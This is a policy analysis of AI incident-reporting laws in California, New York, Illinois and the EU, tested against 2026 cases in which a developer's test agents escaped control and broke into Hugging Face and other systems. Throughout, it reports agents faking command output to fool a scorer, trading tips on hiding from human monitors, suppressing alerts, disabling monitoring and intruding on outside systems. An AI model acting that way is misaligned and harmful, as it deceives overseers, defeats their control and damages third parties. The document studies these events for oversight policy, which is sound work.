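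Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena think the attack was too far removed from mass injury or billion-dollar damage to qualify easily. Almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability raises the possible damage somewhat, so "materially increased" must mean more than that. But the agents did carry out a cyberattack without human supervision and evade their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both. The dispute is about the scale of the harm. A group of 700 agents that could break into Hugging Face might do far more damage to a hospital network or a bank, but the attack did not show that they could.

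A developer must report only if all four elements are present, which favours a company that would rather not report. If a lawyer gave each element a 70% chance and treated them as independent, the chance of all four would be about 24%. The elements are not really independent, but a company with even moderate doubt about each can reasonably conclude that it probably has no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the government needs a report to learn whether an event involved deception or showed greater risk, but the law requires the developer to settle those questions before reporting.

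### The state's finding

On 10 August 2026, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

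That is a fair description of the law, and the limit is sensible, because a stolen laptop at an AI company does not belong in a system meant for catastrophes. But the reply doesn't explain why an attack by a developer's own escaped agents should be treated the same way. Mission Local's account of the hearing also doesn't say which element the state found missing.

The timing also weakens the finding. Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports, so he could not have relied on their public evidence that agents had faked logs. The state has not announced a second assessment. It could reach the same conclusion again, because the element of catastrophic risk is still doubtful, but it would need a better reason than a lack of evidence of deception.

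Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot easily tell, because a developer that reports nothing may have had no reportable incidents.

Mission Local writes that the law also did not cover the German wiki or the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models. The wiki case probably fails the law's catastrophic risk element, because vandalising a neglected website shows less of that risk than breaking into a company. But the agents there exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, which comes closer to deceiving a developer than anything known about Hugging Face in July.

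Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The vetoed bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if no one was injured. However, the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about scale. Wiener's claims about the deadline and the audits are stronger, because SB 1047 would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report and required independent audits.

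### Would the 2023 forum breach qualify?

None of the three state laws would require a report if the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum happened today. The hacker took no model weights and, as far as anyone knows, caused no injury, and no model misbehaved.

A much worse theft could also go unreported. If a foreign intelligence service copied all the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to tell California unless the theft caused death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage. By then the copied model might have been in use for months. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but this would not inform the state that a theft had happened.

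The drafters evidently considered a broader rule. SB 53's whistleblower protections define a critical safety incident to include a theft of weights that causes property damage, but the definition for developers omits property damage.

### What a report contains and who may read it

A California report must include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the date the developer discovered the incident. Without that date, an official could not tell how long the developer took to discover the incident or whether it met the 15-day limit for reporting. The law sets a minimum, so Cal OES could add questions to its form, but a developer might argue that it need not answer them. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

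All three states exempt incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws. Officials may pass the reports to other bodies, including the federal government, though in California and Illinois they must first weigh trade secrets, security and public safety. California's first yearly summary, due from 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined figures. If officials apply the definition as they did in August, the number of incidents in it could easily be zero.

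Large developers send the state summaries of internal risks, by default every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. No other part of these laws gives officials regular information about unreleased models. In California the company may choose another "reasonable" schedule, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to any change.

New York also lets DIGIT share the summaries with other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries, and officials there must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena's complaint that states may keep information important to national security to themselves therefore applies to California and Illinois but much less to New York.

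They also argue that if a company has to report its assessments but the law does not say how thorough they must be, the company has an incentive to assess less. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers risks from internal use, but the developers write the framework themselves.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

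A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This still requires harm, but far less than a catastrophe. One death is enough, and nobody has to show that the model deceived its developer.

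The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Event | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
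| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to both companies.

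The Code's five-day limit is the most relevant to the events of 2026. If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious breach relating to OpenAI's models, the first report was due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI identified its agents. California's 15-day deadline would have been 4 August. The Code also covers stolen weights even if no one has been injured.

It is less certain whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Its duties apply to providers that put a model on the European market. Recital 97, which explains the Act's purpose, says these duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that this describes a research prototype it never meant to release. The Commission could answer that testing a prototype is part of developing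 products, and that a test is no longer purely internal if the model breaks into another company.

OpenAI's position would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, if it was already available in Europe. Even so, the agents ran in a test environment without the public product's safeguards, so a court might have to decide whether the incident involved the model on the market or a different version. OpenAI's report to the Commission about the German wiki doesn't settle the matter, because a company may file a report it considers optional.

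The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is far more than California's $1 million, but the Commission could not impose such fines until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

### Why ordinary breach laws miss these events

Existing breach laws mostly place the duty to report on the victim, which is often the wrong party when an AI agent is the intruder. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in important sectors to tell CISA within 72 hours about substantial cyber incidents on their own systems, once CISA's final rule takes effect. If an agent broke into an electricity company, that company would have to report the incident if it noticed, but the agent's developer would not, unless the developer was in a covered sector and its own systems suffered a qualifying incident.

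The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule did not apply to OpenAI, which was still privately held when its agents attacked Hugging Face. For a listed developer such as Google or Meta, an embarrassing intrusion into a small company might not be material. Because the rule is meant to inform investors, companies report in a public filing, which government officials may not read.

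Whether privacy laws require a report depends on the type of data. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives an organisation 72 hours to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data it controls. The Medicare portal held no individual records, so a similar rule would probably not have applied to that breach. An agent that reads a government's source code and file names may learn a great deal about how to attack its systems without accessing any personal data.

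### Widening the definition

Arnold and Llerena would start by requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. They would also remove deception, which is difficult to prove, as a condition for reporting. Instead, developers would report events likely to change the government's understanding of the risk: unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

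Critics of mandatory reporting object partly to its cost and partly to its focus on speculative harms. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". After 2026, the objection about speculation is weaker for escaped agents, because they have broken into real companies and a government portal. It still has some force against vague categories such as "unexpected behaviour", because language models often behave unexpectedly and a company might report thousands of trivial cases to make sure it complies.

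Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by allowing a brief notice first and a full report later, and by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. The likely volume also seems manageable if the duty covers only acts that reach outside systems. OpenAI had notified just over 100 organisations by 1 October after searching months of activity. A state office could handle a report on each of them, since NCMEC receives about 700 reports a day from OpenAI alone.

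A wider definition would be of limited use if California kept its current deadline. The table is drawn up as if each thing OpenAI's staff noticed before and after the attack had been reportable.

| What staff noticed | Approximate date | Due under a 15-day limit | Due under a 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the open internet | 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Agents using a server as a message board | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
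| Agents in control of that server | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| The Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A 15-day limit would have led to a report before then only on the May observation, while a 72-hour limit would have led to reports on all three earlier observations. A report alone would not have stopped the agents, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to halt a test. But someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to file one, and the leaders who did not know about the message board could have learned of it as a result.

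### Who could make the changes

New York may be able to expand its reporting requirements without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could, for example, ask for the date a developer discovered an incident or for more information after an incident. A company might challenge a regulation that went well beyond the four statutory categories, so legislation would be the surer way to add near-misses.

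California has less flexibility. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident, which decided the Hugging Face case, at any time without a recommendation from the department.

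On 10 November Singer and colleagues published advice on implementing the law. They concluded that California would need to ensure that developers give the government enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen the organisations that assess models, so that officials can check what companies tell them. One member of the group has since joined Cal OES, which may help the advice reach the officials who run the reporting system.

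OpenAI made its own request on 21 August, eleven days after the state's finding, saying in a post that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computers or reaching confidential information, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

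Mandatory monitoring could help developers discover incidents sooner, which no reporting deadline can do. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports it, the proposal would not widen the definition of a reportable incident, so a developer could detect an escape within minutes and still have no duty to tell the state.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb the costs of such rules. The legislature could deal with much of the problem by applying the expensive monitoring rules only to large developers, as SB 53 already does with its framework requirement.

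Illinois's audits could show whether companies follow the rules they already have. An auditor paid by the developer, but with no other financial interest in it, will get access to unredacted documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. The framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a diligent auditor could still look for unreported ones. The legislature could make clear that audits cover incident reports by naming them in the audit clause.

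CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, have considered similar bills, and that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme. This would restore and go beyond the 2023 order's provisions on test results. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI safety institute with power to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the OpenAI incident.

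A federal law might leave some state reporting duties in force. California, New York and Illinois all allow a developer to follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state has designated that standard as at least equivalent to its own. New York would still receive a copy of each incident report at the same time as the federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits, so a federal law without them could replace incident reporting to California but not to Illinois.

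## How governments learn what developers did not report

State officials decided that California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, but the state's attorney general has since learned of many other incidents. According to his November complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Staff, invited investigators, victims, journalists and outside researchers can also alert governments to what developers leave out.

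### Staff

Employees know things that outsiders cannot reconstruct from web traffic, such as who argued for calling the police and who overruled them. In May 2024 Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could have kept people quiet, because they had to decide whether to sign before they knew what the company would do.

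In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter on a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to drop agreements that prohibit criticism, set up an anonymous way for employees to reach boards and regulators, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI's silence about the 2023 forum breach is an example, since it probably broke no law.

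The Washington Post reported a month later that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that the SEC pays for tips. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its terms for departing staff. The SEC's whistleblower rules cover violations of securities law, so they would help an employee who reported an escaped model only if the case involved such a violation, for instance if the company had misled investors about the escape.

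SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The definition excludes contractors, as well as engineers on other teams who happen to see something alarming. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow definition to late amendments. California's general labour law protects other employees who report suspected violations to a government agency, but this is of little use when the event breaks no law.

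The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors and former employees, and protect reports to federal authorities or Congress about security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. It would also protect reports about a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law.

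Neither measure protects someone who talks to a reporter, and most staff accounts have reached the public that way so far. The employees who told Reuters about the German wiki would probably have struggled to use SB 53 anyway, because that case was far from a catastrophic risk. Some employees may have gone to the attorney general instead, and outsiders would not know. Staff also can't report what their company has not noticed, such as the Medicare breach before August.

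### The investigators OpenAI invited

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms they worked under. OpenAI chose the period they would investigate, 26 June to 13 July, although its staff had seen agents on the open internet in May. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh server, which erased the earlier messages.

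The agreement listed seven questions. Six were about which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had compromised its systems;
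- how well it had investigated the attack and planned its repairs.

The investigators also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder reported that METR had wanted such inquiries to cover it. A regulator who read the report would therefore learn a great deal about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed the company's organisational failures.

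OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of this reading. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

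METR also admits it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this. Still, an official investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

Even within these limits, the three investigators could test whether OpenAI had held anything back, and outsiders have no comparable test for a company's blog post. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which they already had. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for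 the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity on the days they studied.

Their findings also bear on whether the attack met the deception part of California's definition. Agents faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small experiments. They were mostly preparing to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". These findings weaken the argument that OpenAI had a duty to report, though deceiving a developer's scorer might still count as deceiving the developer.

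The investigators were probably right to accept OpenAI's terms. Refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, including its mistaken explanation of the motive. The investigators had agreed to two days and got six, with more data each time, so being on the premises gave them some leverage. The danger is that OpenAI gets credit for an independent investigation of the whole affair, even though it chose the dates and kept its own conduct out of scope.

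### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Government investigators can ask about the matters that OpenAI excluded. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September 2026. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company, and invites the public to send in information about similar cases.

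The most informative result known so far is OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control, which gives a state government a total that the three invited investigators had no permission to look for. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some of the cases may have been trivial. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, therefore does not establish that there were 80 similar attacks.

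Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November could reveal more, because each side in a civil case can normally demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Those demands are likely to cover what OpenAI knew and when. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's own August chronology says staff noticed forbidden internet access in May. Both could be true if the staff who noticed did not understand what they had seen. Internal messages from that time might show what they understood.

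However, a company that responds to a subpoena with every record it has may still give an incomplete answer if its AI agents can switch off the monitoring that produces those records. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' account of the complaint.

### The FTC and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a wider inquiry. A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the inquiry covered OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Singh adds that Iowa's attorney general was leading a group from 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that wanted information about the Hugging Face attack.

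In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the agency also intends to make senior executives testify under oath. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that other AI companies would get demands later. Neither company is publicly known to have produced anything yet, and the FTC normally keeps such material confidential. Its legal concern is whether companies deceived or harmed consumers, so it may have little interest in an incident where an agent damaged a foreign government's website.

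Members of Congress have mostly relied on letters, which a company can ignore. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. He thought continuing to test after staff detected the behaviour was reckless (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers. Mission Local also wrote in September that members had demanded key records from the company "to little avail".

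Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue agents the day before his deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents, and several senators agreed. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

Congress may press AI developers harder in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold subpoena power from 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), their plans include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is also reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting.

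A criminal investigation could in principle reach further than any of these, but the main federal hacking law is poorly suited to such cases. Prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no person at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybercrime official, said he would not look to that law as it stands (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argued that after several such hacks a company can no longer say it did not know its models might do this. That is a reasonable point about negligence, but a company can know that a model might break in somewhere without knowing that it is doing so.

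### Who spoke first

The table sorts 16 of the main cases by who first told the public. It leaves out threat reports and complaints about distillation, which developers choose to publish.

| First to tell the public | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Phishing of OpenAI's staff; Anthropic's first three break-ins (one case); its fourth break-in; its visa applications; OpenAI's agents at state agencies in New South Wales and Victoria (one case) | 5 |
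| Victim | Hugging Face; the Medicare portal, announced by Australia's prime minister | 2 |
| Journalist | OpenAI's forum breach; access to Mythos Preview; the Tumbler Ridge account; the German wiki; ten more websites with agents' messages | 5 |
| Outside researcher | The US Department of Education; the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 2 |
| Employee, by name | The unidentified incident that Aschenbrenner mentioned | 1 |
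| Prosecutor | Theft by a Google engineer | 1 |

Some cases could be classified differently. Outside researchers did much of the work behind the stories about the wiki and the ten websites, and employees were probably behind others in the journalists' row. The table omits the Census Bureau and SEC cases because they could go in two rows. The New York Times broke the story, but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* treats them as OpenAI's own disclosure. In three cases, a developer told an authority before the public heard: the Google theft, the Medicare breach and the Tumbler Ridge account, which was reported after the shooting.

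Four of the developers' five disclosures came after Hugging Face announced its break-in, perhaps because developers became more open or because they started looking for incidents.

Developers kept quiet about two thirds of the events in the table, but it leaves out those that nobody has exposed, so two thirds is not a reliable estimate for all events. Suppose outsiders have exposed ten events that developers kept to themselves. The total number of such events would be 20 if outsiders find half of them, but 200 if they find one in twenty. Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two independent lists, but these sources are not independent, since one company's disclosure sometimes prompted another to search its logs.

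The rows also vary greatly in how much they cover. One row covers the three break-ins that Anthropic announced together, and another covers ten websites. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies by July. OpenAI's count for the attorney general is five times the number of rows in the table.

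## Why developers report some events and keep others

Developers were the first to publicly disclose only five of the 16 main cases, yet they complained to members of Congress about Chinese copying without being asked. Self-interest is the obvious reason, and a simple calculation shows how much of the record it can explain.

### The price of silence

Suppose a developer discovers an embarrassing event. Telling others costs it *C*, in lost customers, lawsuits and staff time. If it keeps quiet and the event never comes out, it pays nothing. If the event does come out, it pays *C* anyway, plus an extra *L* for having hidden it. With *p* as the chance of exposure, silence costs *p*(*C* + *L*) on average. Silence is therefore cheaper than telling when

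*p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The amounts in the table are invented and in millions of dollars. In the first row, *C* and *L* are both 100.

| Invented case | Cost of telling | Cost of silence if the event comes out | Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| $1 million fine for silence | 100 | 201 | 49.8% |
| $600 million fine for silence | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
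| Confidential report, no fine | 20 | 200 | 10% |

A $1 million fine, which Brookings gives as California's maximum per violation, barely changes the decision. The $600 million fine is based on the European maximum of 3% of turnover, for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. In the last row, the developer tells only a government, in confidence.

The last row is based on a guess that a confidential report costs a developer a fifth as much as a public one. A different guess would change the threshold, but governments can still encourage reporting by lowering its cost as well as by penalizing developers that don't report.

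The chance of exposure grows with the number of people who know. If 14 employees know and each independently has a 5% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. In the first row, that is just enough to make disclosing the event cheaper than hiding it. The chance also grows with time. If it is 20% each year, it reaches 36% after two years and 59% after four, so an executive who expects to leave soon may hide an event that the company would do better to disclose.

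Lawsuits can make a developer more or less likely to report an event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. But *No news is good news* cites studies in which managers disclosed bad news early to avoid litigation costs. Adding $50 million for lawsuits to *C* raises the threshold in the first row from 50% to 60%, while adding the same amount to *L* instead lowers the threshold to 40%.

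### Where the calculation fits the cases

When telling brings a benefit, as it can when the wrongdoer is a rival, *C* is negative and the calculation predicts a report every time. The complaints about distillation and the threat reports about hackers fit this prediction well. But it is too strong, because developers don't publish most of their bans, and Google described copying without naming a company. Writing up a case takes staff time and can show abusers how the company caught them, so *C* is probably not negative for every minor case.

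The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum is harder to explain this way. OpenAI told its employees at an all-hands meeting, which made a leak more likely, but did not tell the public or the FBI. Silence could still have been cheaper if the executives expected a leak to do little extra damage. If *C* were $100 million and *L* only $10 million, the threshold would be 91%. The executives may also not have made any such calculation.

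Anthropic's disclosure of its first three break-ins is harder to explain by self-interest. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims the company had reached had not noticed anything. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach either. The chance of exposure looked low in both cases, yet the developers told the victims.

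Outsiders don't know *p* or *C*, so anyone can make the calculation fit by choosing values afterwards. One could argue, for example, that Hugging Face's disclosure raised *p* by prompting journalists and researchers to search. OpenAI's admission may also have lowered *C* for Anthropic, which listed several ways its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. Some of the people who made the decisions may simply have thought that the victims ought to know.

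The Tumbler Ridge account fits this calculation worst. A private call to the police in June 2025 would have done OpenAI little harm, and the company said it was worried about distressing a young user. The calculation also applies only when the people who decide whether to report an event know about it. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who might have told a government did not.

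### Should governments read silence as bad news?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, companies cannot gain by keeping quiet. *Module 4*, Duke University lecture slides by Jiang (2025), gives an example in which companies have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each can either prove its value to buyers or say nothing.

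Buyers first assume that a silent company is average and offer ½. Every company worth more than ½ then proves its value. The silent ones now average ¼, so those worth more than ¼ prove their value too. The average of the rest falls to ⅛, and this continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing. If developers' safety records worked like this, a government could assume the worst about any developer that said nothing.

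The argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing and outsiders know the company has something to disclose. Neither is true of AI incidents. Even a small cost keeps some companies from disclosing. If proving its value costs a company 0.1, every company worth less than 0.2 stays silent.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. In the version of his theory that Jiang sets out, a manager may have no news at all. Outsiders then can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or knows nothing, so they give it some benefit of the doubt. Let *q* be the chance that a company has no news. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Jiang's equation implies that companies with news keep quiet if their value is below

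√*q* / (1 + √*q*).

If *q* is 90%, about 49% of the companies that have news hide it. If *q* is 1%, about 9% do.

Before July 2026, officials had little reason to suspect that a developer's agents were breaking into other companies, so *q* would have seemed high. Hugging Face's announcement lowered it. Jiang notes that bad news from its peers makes a company more likely to disclose its own, and most of the developers' own disclosures did follow that announcement. But Anthropic, at least, had no news to withhold before then because it had not looked for any. The theory treats *q* as fixed, but a developer can stay honestly ignorant by not searching its logs.

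Outsiders may also be too trusting when a developer reports nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. Governments get little such feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer kept from them.

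The best comparison outside AI is cyberattacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compare attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that others exposed. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a disclosure and 3.56% after an exposure. The researchers conclude that companies hid the more severe attacks, and separate measures of the damage support this. Part of the larger fall may have been a penalty for hiding the attack (*L* in the calculation above).

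They also estimate that managers disclosed an attack once investors thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. That figure may not apply to AI developers, whose incidents are often attacks by their own agents on someone else. But developers, too, are probably more likely to disclose an incident when outsiders already suspect it.

A government could create that suspicion by asking regularly. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models, partly because such reports don't give developers a reason to rush assessments just before a release. If each report also had to state whether the developer had found any escaped agents, a developer that had found one would have to disclose it or lie, and lying is legally riskier than omitting it.

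### Explanations that need no bad motive

Developers sometimes don't report an event because nobody at the company knows about it. That explanation fits Anthropic's break-ins, since neither the company nor its testing partner realised that the test machines had internet access. It also fits the first weeks after the Medicare breach. It does not fit OpenAI in May and June, when one team saw agents on the internet and other staff handled an alarm, though those staff may not have thought it remarkable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it.

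The size of the logs only partly explains why developers find incidents late. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes to search, which could well take months. But Anthropic began reviewing its 141,006 test runs on a Thursday and had found three break-ins by the end of Friday, though it missed a fourth. The earliest break-in dated from April, so most of the delay came from not searching sooner.

Verification takes time too, and early accounts can be wrong. The Record reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face first gave different accounts of how Hugging Face's systems were breached. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face mentioned a malicious dataset. A few days of checking is therefore reasonable. Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying the break-ins. OpenAI took at least 29 days over the Medicare breach and still got the credentials wrong.

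A developer also has a good reason not to publish a flaw that nobody has repaired. Australian officials wanted OpenAI to stay quiet while they fixed the Medicare portal. But the owner has to know about a flaw to repair it, so this reason doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software a day after finding the compromised server. The need to keep unrepaired flaws secret cannot justify the month OpenAI waited before telling Services Australia.

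Developers sometimes didn't know whom to tell. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had to ask the province how to reach the RCMP, and Anthropic was still trying to contact its third victim when it published. This doesn't explain why the FBI wasn't told about the forum breach, since an American company can easily contact the FBI. Developers also reached senators without difficulty to complain about Alibaba.

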